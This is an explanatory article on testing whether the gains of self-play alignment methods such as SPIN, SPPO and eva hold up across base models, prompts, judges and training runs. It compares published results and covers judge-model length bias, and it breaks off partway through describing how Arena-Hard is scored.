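# How to test whether a self-play alignment method's gains generalise across models, prompts and benchmarks

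## What self-play methods do and what a claim of generality says

Self-play is a way of training a computer program by having it compete with itself. It comes from games, where TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, both became strong by playing against themselves. The rules of those games determine who has won. A self-play method for language models needs another way to judge answers, because no rule determines which of two answers to a request for travel advice is better.

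In a self-play method for language models, a model learns from data it produces itself, by competing with an earlier copy, ranking its own responses or setting itself tasks. Some methods also rewrite their training prompts, usually to make them harder or more varied, which researchers call prompt evolution. Since early 2024 many research groups have proposed such methods for alignment, the work of fitting a model's behaviour to what people want. Their papers typically start from one or two models, called base models, score the result on a few chat benchmarks, and conclude that the method improves alignment. Showing that the improvement would also appear with another base model, other prompts or another kind of test takes separate evidence.

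### Preference pairs and Direct Preference Optimization

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model builds a response from small pieces of text called tokens. Each token has a probability given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Fine-tuning is further training, after the initial training on large text collections, that changes which responses are probable.

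*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu et al., 2024) describes two forms of data for this purpose. The first is a prompt with a good answer, which supervised fine-tuning makes more probable. The second is preference data, which consists of a prompt, several responses and a record of which ones people preferred. Its smallest unit is the preference pair, a winner and a loser for the same prompt. Developers can train a reward model on many pairs to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable.

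Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assumed that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. They also kept the usual training aim, which is a high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The best model under that aim has an exact formula. Solved for the reward, the formula gives each response a score that depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. In a comparison of two responses that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

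$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winner, $y_l$ the loser, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times more probable a response is under the model in training than under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

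The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a pair starts at about 0.693, because both ratios equal 1. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss drops to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in each update. Because the loss depends only on how the winner's ratio compares with the loser's, it can also fall when both responses become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

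The formula does not specify where the pairs come from, so they can come from people, a stronger model, or the model being trained.

### Self-play against an earlier copy

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs a set of prompts with reference answers. In each round, the current model writes a response to every prompt. SPIN pairs each response with the reference answer and labels the reference answer the winner and the response the loser, whatever their actual quality. A new copy of the model trains on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, using the previous round's model as the reference model. The new copy then becomes the opponent and writes the losing responses for the next round.

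In the game Chen and colleagues set up, the new model learns to tell reference answers from its predecessor's responses, and in doing so moves towards the reference answers itself. They proved that training stops changing the model only when its responses have the same distribution as the reference answers. They acknowledge that a fixed set of answers therefore limits how good the model can become. They describe the answers as human-annotated, but those in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI models through the company's Turbo interface.

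Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, class SPIN as self-play imitation and point out that it trains the model in the wrong direction on some prompts, because the reference answer is no better than the model's own response, or is partly worse. This presumably happens more often with stronger base models, since fewer reference answers are better than their own.

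### Self-play as a game between responses

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses a small reward model that compares responses two at a time, instead of reference answers. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise comparison because preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score per response cannot represent. They therefore treated alignment as a game between two models, in which each writes a response and gains when its response is preferred. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no other model beats more than half the time on average.

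In their experiments one round ran as follows.

1. The current model writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters that learned from human preference data, compares the five with one another. The average of its verdicts gives each response an estimated win rate $\hat{P}$ against the model's own output.
3. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring response and drops the rest.
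4. The model trains to make the following squared error small for each response it kept, where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $\eta$ a constant that sets the size of the step:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

5. The updated model starts the next round on fresh prompts. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds.

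A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss gives each response its own target, so widening the gap between winner and loser is not enough to minimise it.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, the average of the models from successive rounds approaches the equilibrium. This does not guarantee general improvement, because the theorem concerns one source of preferences and one distribution of prompts, which in practice are PairRM and the training prompts. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, make the same point about a related method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). Its theory guarantees improvement over the previous round under the preferences used in training, but this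 does not imply that benchmark scores rise. They add that even this guarantee does not carry over to the practical version, which uses finite samples and approximate ratings.

### Asymmetric self-play between a creator and a solver

SPIN and SPPO both take their prompts from an existing dataset. In asymmetric self-play, a creator writes the prompts and a solver learns to answer them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2017 and 2018 on navigation and control, in which one agent set goals for another to reach. With language models, a typical round has these steps.

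1. The creator writes new prompts, from nothing or by rewriting the starting prompts, the ones the method begins with.
2. A filter decides which of them enter the training pool. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) treats this "data gate" as a component in its own right.
3. The solver writes one or more responses to each prompt.
4. A reward model or some other check scores the responses.
5. The solver trains on the scores, through DPO or through reinforcement learning.
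6. The creator moves towards prompts that are difficult for the solver as it now stands, and the next round begins.

One model can be both creator and solver. The methods differ most in how they reward the creator, which should avoid prompts that are too easy or far too hard because the solver learns little from either. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares several designs. One rewards the creator most for questions that the solver answers correctly at an intermediate rate, and another bases the reward on how much the solver's answers vary. In eva, the method from *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the creator mainly rewrites the prompts on which the solver's responses differ most in reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports that in long training runs, the quality of the problems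 decays if the creator's reward depends only on the solver's performance.

Where answers are checkable, as in mathematics and code, a program can score them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), for example, a single model sets itself coding tasks and solves them. Most self-play research now uses tasks with checkable answers, according to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026). Programs can't check responses to open-ended requests in this way. *G-Zero* (2026) instead takes its signal from how far a hint shifts the solver's response, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role alongside the creator and solver.

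The creator complicates a claim of generality, because running the same creator-solver code on a different base model produces different training prompts. Yu and colleagues had several models write queries without starting prompts and found that each covered a markedly different range. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of query in a set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 lower. Queries that drew on a whole dataset of starting prompts scored 29.1.

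### Chat benchmarks and the two meanings of alignment

Papers on open-ended self-play rely on three benchmarks. All three replace human raters with a judge model, a language model that scores or compares responses during evaluation.

- AlpacaEval 2.0 is the share of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's response to one of its own, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added the now common correction for response length.
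- Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult user prompts from 250 topics, on which a judge compares each response with that of a fixed opponent.
- MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 gives each answer a score without comparing it to another.

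A method that raises these scores improves alignment in the sense that judges prefer the model's responses. "Improves alignment" can also mean that the model has become safer or more honest, for instance that it refuses to help with a crime or admits when it does not know something. Judges can prefer a response for its thoroughness and confident tone even when it is false.

The literature moves between these two meanings of alignment. Cao and colleagues open their survey with the aim of "helpful, harmless and honest" models, but explain in a footnote that by "alignment" they mean the post-training process and not steering the model. Wu and colleagues start from the difficulty of making models reliable, safe and ethical, then evaluate SPPO on the three chat benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the leaderboard's six tests, one (TruthfulQA) concerns honesty and none concerns safety. Ye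 and colleagues call the chat benchmarks "alignment benchmarks". The prompts in these benchmarks give little support for the wider meaning. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues selected prompts by seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Technical accuracy is close to honesty, but none of the seven concerns harm.

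### A gain depends on four things

The gain of a method is the score after training minus the score of a stated comparison model, often the base model itself. It is tempting to treat it as a property of the method, like the boiling point of a liquid. It is better to write it as a quantity with four inputs:

$$G(b, p, m, r) = S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{comparison}}$$

Here $b$ is the base model, and $p$ is the prompts the method starts from and those in the test. The measure $m$ includes the judge, the opponent and the scoring rule. The training run $r$ is included because the order of the data and the sampled responses vary by chance between runs. A published result gives $G$ for one or a few combinations of these variables, and a general claim extends that result to combinations nobody has tried.

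The study by Tsai and colleagues illustrates these inputs. In DNO, the model learns from pairs drawn from its own responses and those of a stronger teacher, and another model rates the responses. The original results, including the tests of the method's separate parts, used a single base model. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on two others. With GPT-4o as teacher and rater, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.71% to 45.32% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a gain of 13.6 points, and from 6.77% to 18.44% for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a gain of 11.7. These results are evidence about $b$, but they add only two models.

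The same study also shows why $m$ matters. When a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as rater, the Llama run kept 62% of its gain as measured against GPT-4o, but only 45% as measured against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613. The two comparisons used the same trained models and differed only in the opponent. All the results come from single runs, so the study provides no evidence about $r$. GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

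SPPO's results vary similarly. Wu and colleagues report length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 11.4 points for a Mistral model and 15.9 for a Llama model. But the Mistral model's MT-Bench score rose only from 7.51 to 7.59 on a ten-point scale.

The table below uses invented figures for one imaginary method. Each row supports a different claim, and each needs variation in a different factor.

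| Claim | Base model | Test prompts | Measure | Training run | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It worked here | A | Set 1 | Judge's win rate | Runs 1, 2 and 3 | +10, +7, +9 |
| It works on new prompts | A | Set 2 | Judge's win rate | Run 1 | +4 |
| It works on new models | B | Set 1 | Judge's win rate | One run on B | +1 |
| It works by other measures | A | Set 1 | Share of responses without false statements | Run 1 | −2 |

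All four rows can be true of the same method. The top row alone gives good reason to believe that the method worked on model A, with those prompts and that judge, and that luck in a single run does not explain the gain. It gives no evidence about the +1 or the −2. Testing one new model also does not settle the claim about new models, which can mean that the average gain is positive or, more strongly, that nearly every new model would gain.

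Some of these claims also take more work to test than others. Testing new prompts or measures only requires another evaluation of an existing model, and Li and colleagues report that an Arena-Hard evaluation costs about $20 per model. A repeated run or a new base model requires training again from the start, which for SPPO took three rounds on eight A100 processors. This may partly explain why papers add benchmarks more readily than base models or repeated runs. Results on an added benchmark can be harder to interpret than they look, because going from AlpacaEval 2.0 to Arena-Hard changes the prompts, the opponent and often the judge together. If the gain shrinks, the two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the prompts or the measure caused the change.

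## What the papers that introduce these methods report

Ye and colleagues report that eva raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.6% to 60.1%. Their paper includes enough other comparisons to estimate how much of that rise came from eva and how much another round of almost any training would have produced.

### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

The experiments start from gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter model that Google tuned to follow instructions. The starting prompts are 10,000 from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose prompts mostly come from people. The model first goes through one ordinary round of DPO on these prompts. Each eva round after that has four steps.

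1. The model writes six responses to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM-8B scores them. The gap between the best and the worst score is the prompt's informativeness:

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i)$$

2. The procedure draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probability in proportion to informativeness. A prompt with a gap of 0.6 has three times the chance of a prompt with a gap of 0.2.
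3. A language model rewrites each of these prompts four times, following fixed instructions. Some instructions ask for a harder version, with an extra constraint or more steps of reasoning, and others ask for a new prompt inspired by the old one. The new training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
4. The model writes six responses to each prompt in the new set. The best and the worst form a preference pair, and DPO continues from the last checkpoint, the saved copy of the model from the previous round.

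The first step uses regret, the gap between the model's reward on a prompt and the reward that the best possible model would earn. Since the best possible model isn't available, the procedure uses the best of the six responses instead. All six responses score badly if a prompt is far too hard and well if it is too easy. The gap is small in both cases, so the procedure moves towards prompts that the model handles well only some of the time. In theory, a model that minimises its largest regret has a worst-case guarantee for any prompts it is later given. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may not reach the equilibrium on which this guarantee depends.

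The creator in these experiments consists of a sampling rule and a set of rewriting instructions. It does not learn, and Ye and colleagues leave a trainable creator to future work. Their appendix lists gemma-2-9b-it and gemini-1.5-pro as the default models for rewriting prompts. They describe the second as orders of magnitude larger than the model being trained. Where Gemini wrote the new prompts, some of the gain may come from a stronger model's help, and "self-play" describes the method only loosely.

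### Results with DPO

By far the largest DPO gain was the 8.5-point rise on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 55.01% to 55.35%. The MT-Bench score rose from 8.66 to 8.90, almost entirely because the score on second-turn follow-up questions rose from 8.32 to 8.75. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts share features with follow-up questions.

Longer responses probably explain part of the difference between the two win rates. The average response on Arena-Hard grew by 13% in the eva round, and the Arena-Hard win rate is not corrected for length. On AlpacaEval, Ye and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points without the length correction and 0.3 points with it.

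Scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness barely changed. The largest rise was 0.4 points, on the broad knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, and the largest fall was 0.6, on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 24.56% to 24.26%, even though eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding from round to round. Both GSM8K scores are suspiciously low. Wu and colleagues measured 75.89% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a slightly smaller model, so the test set-up probably understated Gemma's ability. The flat score is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma's mathematical ability improved or declined.

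### Five comparisons for one score

The eva model scored 60.1% on Arena-Hard. Its gain depends on which model it is compared with, and Ye and colleagues report results for at least five models that could serve as the baseline.

| Comparison model | Its Arena-Hard score (%) | Gain of eva (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, before any DPO | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| The checkpoint after one round of DPO | 51.6 | 8.5 |
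| A further round on informative prompts, without rewriting | 55.3 | 4.8 |
| A further round on rewritten prompts, without regard to informativeness | 57.5 | 2.6 |
| A further round on new human prompts | 59.8 | 0.3 |

The abstract uses the second row. That comparison is accurate, but the checkpoint had one fewer round of training than the eva model, so the 8.5-point difference includes any gain from the extra round itself. The last row compares models trained for the same number of rounds on the same number of prompts. There, the model trained on a further 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts scores almost as well on Arena-Hard as the one trained on rewritten prompts. It scores slightly better on AlpacaEval (55.74% against 55.35%) and worse on MT-Bench (8.64 against 8.90).

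The two rows in between test the parts of the method separately. Rewriting prompts without regard to informativeness brings 5.9 of the 8.5 points, so the selection rule that distinguishes eva from earlier rewriting methods adds 2.6. The run without rewriting is harder to interpret because it used only the informative subset and therefore had fewer distinct prompts. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether differences of two or three points exceed chance, and the appendix lists a single random seed, 42.

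There is better evidence that selection matters in some way. When Ye and colleagues favoured prompts with a small gap instead of a large one, the score was only 52.3%, close to the checkpoint's 51.6%. Sampling by the variance of the rewards gave 54.8%, which is 5.3 points below sampling by the gap. This is puzzling, because both quantities measure how widely the rewards spread. With six responses, the variance must lie between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap, so the two should put prompts in a similar order, although sampling by variance concentrates more heavily on the top of the list. Ye and colleagues nevertheless found only a weak correlation between them. A 5.3-point difference between two such similar rules is a reason for caution about the smaller differences in the table.

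The tie with human prompts is also specific to DPO. Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison with three other training algorithms: SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. The last two are relatives of DPO that need no reference model.

| Training algorithm | Gain over the previous checkpoint | Gain over new human prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| SPPO | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| ORPO | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| SimPO | 8.4 | 6.1 |

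On both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, eva outperformed human prompts in all four comparisons. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the differences ranged from −0.4 to 1.5 points. The pattern suggests a modest advantage that varies a lot with the algorithm. SimPO and DPO reached about the same score with eva, but SimPO gained much more because it had reached only 54.6% with human prompts.

Ye and colleagues count even a tie with human prompts as a success, because they see the method's purpose as matching those results without new human prompts. Their reinforcement learning results support this better than their DPO results. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the others the model wrote for the same prompt. An eva model that began with 10,000 human prompts and trained on 30,000 prompts in total reached 62.4% on Arena-Hard, while ordinary RLOO with 60,000 human prompts reached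 62.7%.

This argument about cost is fair where good prompts are scarce, but it does not establish that training on rewritten prompts improves a model more than training on human prompts. The abstract's figure for RLOO, a rise from 52.6% to 62.4%, also combines the effect of eva with that of more prompts, because the second model trained on three times as many as the first. With equal numbers of prompts, eva reached 57.3%, a gain of 4.7 points rather than 9.8.

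### More rounds and more prompts

The appendix extends the DPO comparison to more rounds and larger prompt sets. In every row of the table, round 1 is the first round of ordinary DPO. The results are Arena-Hard win rates in percent.

| Training prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 10,000 per round | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
| eva, 10,000 per round | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
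| Human, 20,000 per round | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| eva, 20,000 per round | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| eva, 60,000 per round | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | – |

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva scored 62.2% after three rounds, compared with 61.2% after three rounds on human prompts. However, eva's three rounds followed an initial DPO round, which the human-prompt series counts as one of its three. After three rounds in total, eva scored 62.0%, compared with 61.2% for human prompts.

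With 20,000 prompts per round, eva finished more than 14 points ahead, mainly because the baseline's score collapsed. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the model trained on human prompts lost some of its capacity to learn, a known problem in long training runs, and that fresh rewritten prompts protect against this. But the human prompts themselves can hardly be the cause, because three rounds of 20,000 use all 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and training on the same 60,000 in a single round gave 58.9%, compared with 46.8% over three rounds. This suggests that the training schedule or its settings caused the drop, and Ye and colleagues write that they had no time to search the settings extensively. A better-tuned baseline might have kept its score. However, eva's own runs did not collapse under the same conditions, which is some evidence that the method tolerates poor settings better.

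The benefit was smaller when human prompts were plentiful. In the row for 60,000 prompts, the first eva round added 0.7 points, compared with 8.5 when the model had seen only 10,000. The next round at 60,000 added another 2.3 points.

### What Ye and colleagues varied, and what they held fixed

Ye and colleagues added eva to six training algorithms, and all six improved on Arena-Hard. Four of them learn from responses that an earlier checkpoint wrote before the round began. The other two, RLOO and an online form of DPO, learn from fresh responses throughout the round.

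They also tried four reward models. With DPO, replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 27-billion-parameter one raised the Arena-Hard score only from 60.1% to 60.3%. It also raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 0.8 points but lowered MT-Bench from 8.90 to 8.75. With SPPO, a larger version of PairRM improved all three scores, raising Arena-Hard from 58.9% to 60.2%.

The choice of rewriting method made more difference. Instructions asking for greater complexity gave 60.6%, the default instructions 60.1%, instructions asking for better quality 58.7%, and an older method, Self-Instruct, 57.2%. All four beat the checkpoint, but only the first two beat the 59.8% from new human prompts. The conclusion that eva matches or surpasses human prompts under DPO therefore depends on which rewriting method the creator uses.

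Every run began with gemma-2-9b-it and took its starting prompts from UltraFeedback. The claim by Ye and colleagues that eva "universally improves" reinforcement learning of both kinds therefore covers different training algorithms applied to one model and one source of prompts. With another base model, the sampling rule would pick different prompts, and a model already tuned on many difficult prompts might gain less from seeing more of them. The many variations in the paper give good reason to expect that eva would work again with Gemma under a new training algorithm, but they provide little evidence about Llama or Mistral models.

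The main judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, also stayed the same, so a change of judge is unlikely to explain why the gain was large on Arena-Hard and small on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

### SPPO against two versions of DPO

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on two base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models' scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose in each of three rounds. Mistral went from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5%, and Llama went from 22.9% to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8%. Each model made more than half of its total gain in the first round.

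Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral model rose from 12.6% to 23.3%. Its MT-Bench score fell to 7.21 in the first round, for reasons Wu and colleagues could not identify, and passed its starting level only in the third. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 65.74 to 66.75 after two rounds, then fell to 66.40 after the third. Wu and colleagues mention the "alignment tax", the idea that training on preferences can weaken a model's other abilities. The Llama model's leaderboard average rose by 1.9 points, with more than half of the gain coming from TruthfulQA, while its GSM8K score fell by 1.0. Wu and colleagues report Arena-Hard and MT-Bench results only for the Mistral model, so results from both base models support the claim only on AlpacaEval and the leaderboard.

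As with eva, SPPO's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. Wu and colleagues compared it with two models trained by repeated rounds of DPO, one they trained themselves and one published by Snorkel AI. Both DPO models started from the same Mistral model and used UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM.

| Model after three rounds | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, plain (%) | Open LLM Leaderboard average |
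|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Wu and colleagues | 22.30 | 23.39 | 64.52 |
| DPO, trained by Snorkel AI | 26.39 | 30.22 | 66.31 |
| SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 66.40 |

SPPO leads the first DPO model by 6.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and the second, Snorkel's, by 2.1. The two implementations of DPO therefore differ by 4.1 points, more than SPPO's lead over the better one. SPPO also beats Snorkel's model by 2.6 points on Arena-Hard and is level with it on MT-Bench, at 7.59 and 7.58. Its one clear advantage over Snorkel's model is that its responses are about a fifth shorter.

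Wu and colleagues also had the Mistral model, before SPPO training, write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that PairRM rated highest. This raised its length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 22.5%, nearly half of SPPO's total gain. PairRM's preferences evidently agree in part with those of the GPT-4 Turbo judge, and SPPO trains the model towards those preferences so that it needs to write only one response. Applying the same selection to the trained model raised its score by another 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had not over-optimised the model against PairRM, that is, raised its PairRM scores at the expense of real quality.

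Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose the training settings, comparing responses to held-out UltraFeedback prompts. When they used it to compare the finished models, the competing method IPO beat SPPO in the last round, although IPO did much worse on AlpacaEval. They attribute the PairRM result to IPO's longer responses, which PairRM tends to favour.

### SPIN's gains in later experiments

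When Chen and colleagues introduced SPIN, they trained one base model, Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full, on 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The model's average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78.

Two later papers reran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B for its main comparison, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduces T-SPIN, used Zephyr-7B. Each paper averaged scores from ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The two sets of tests differ, so the scores in the table are comparable only between methods on the same base model.

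| Method and base model | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN peaked in the third round on both models and then declined. After five rounds it had gained 2.1 points on Zephyr and only 0.2 on Mistral. The Mistral gain was 0.9 points after round three, so any published gain should be reported with the number of rounds.

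The averages also hide large changes on single tests. On Mistral, SPIN's GSM8K score fell from 40.26% to 34.70% after its average peaked, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the drop in the average. On Zephyr, SPIN's whole gain comes from GSM8K and from IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Its IFEval score rose from 2.76% to 22.88%, while its scores on the other eight tests fell by 1.1 points on average. Almost nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain comes from the same two tests.

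Both groups trace the decline to the form of SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between the reference answer and the model's own response. Suppose the model has improved so far that the two are identical. The gap is then zero whatever the model does next, every possible model minimises the loss equally well, and training has no direction. SPACE instead treats the reference answer and the response as two separate items to classify. With equal numbers of each, and with $\rho$ as before for the ratio of new to old probability, its loss is

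$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log \rho(y)\right) + \log \sigma\left(-\log \rho(y')\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the reference answer and $y'$ the model's response. If the two are identical, this loss is smallest when $\rho = 1$, so a model that has reached the reference answers stays there. T-SPIN takes another route and adds a third response, which the untrained model wrote before the first round. The loss rewards the model for preferring the reference answer to its latest response, and its latest response to the original one. The second preference still gives training a direction after the first has faded.

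The explanation holds in the limiting case where the model reproduces the reference answers word for word, but a seven-billion-parameter model is unlikely to do that with long answers after three rounds. Other measurements in the two papers fit the observed decline better. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that during SPIN's first round the reference answers became less probable relative to the starting model. The model's own responses lost probability even faster, so the gap between the two still widened. In the second round on Zephyr, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that for nearly half of the examples the reference answer had a higher reward under SPIN's formula than the model's own response, but a lower probability. SPIN's objective can therefore improve while the model becomes less likely to produce the answers it should imitate.

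Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers is a harder baseline to beat than the base model. On Zephyr, it averaged 40.65 with the same 50,000 examples and 42.01 with all 200,000. SPIN's best round averaged 41.14, about half a point above the first figure and below the second. T-SPIN passed both in its second round, with 42.56. By this comparison, ordinary training on the same data could have produced most of SPIN's gain on Zephyr.

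These results weaken the general claim for SPIN, but they come from researchers with a competing method. The two papers share several authors at Nanjing University and Alibaba, so their results count as one research group's finding on two closely related models (Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B). However, Wang, Chen and colleagues cite two other groups that observed unstable training with SPIN.

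All the base models in these experiments have between seven and nine billion parameters, and none of the main results includes a measure of variation between training runs.

| Method | Base models | Judges in the evaluation | Spread across random seeds | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full | GPT-4 | None given | MT-Bench, Open LLM Leaderboard |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, PairRM | None given | AlpacaEval 2.0, Open LLM Leaderboard; Arena-Hard and MT-Bench for Mistral only |
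| eva | gemma-2-9b-it | GPT-4 Turbo | None given; one seed (42) | AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness |
| SPACE | Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full | None | None given | Ten tests with checkable answers |
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B-SFT-Full, Mistral-7B | None | None given | Ten tests with checkable answers |

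## Win rates awarded by judge models

The chat scores for SPIN, SPPO and eva come from verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Using a judge model makes it practical to run a benchmark after every round of training, but the verdicts depend on the judge's biases as well as the quality of the responses. Each benchmark also has its own rule for turning verdicts into a score.

### How each benchmark computes its score

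AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the tested model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. The judge receives each pair of responses in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better. The plain win rate is the average of these probabilities.

That average rewards length. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To remove the effect, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, an opponent $b$ and an instruction $x$, the regression predicts

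$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is the weight of length in the verdicts. The third term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the opponent. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. If $\phi$ is 1 and the models are otherwise equal, a response one standard deviation longer wins 68% of the time, and one two standard deviations longer wins 72%.

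The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. This correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction removes the effect of length on the score, so it can also remove credit for detail that readers would want. It works less well if a model's responses are nearly all long or nearly all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the estimate needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them. Training that lengthens almost every response could therefore make the corrected score unreliable.

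Arena-Hard compares each response with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates the pair on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It does this in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts for 500 prompts. The benchmark then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

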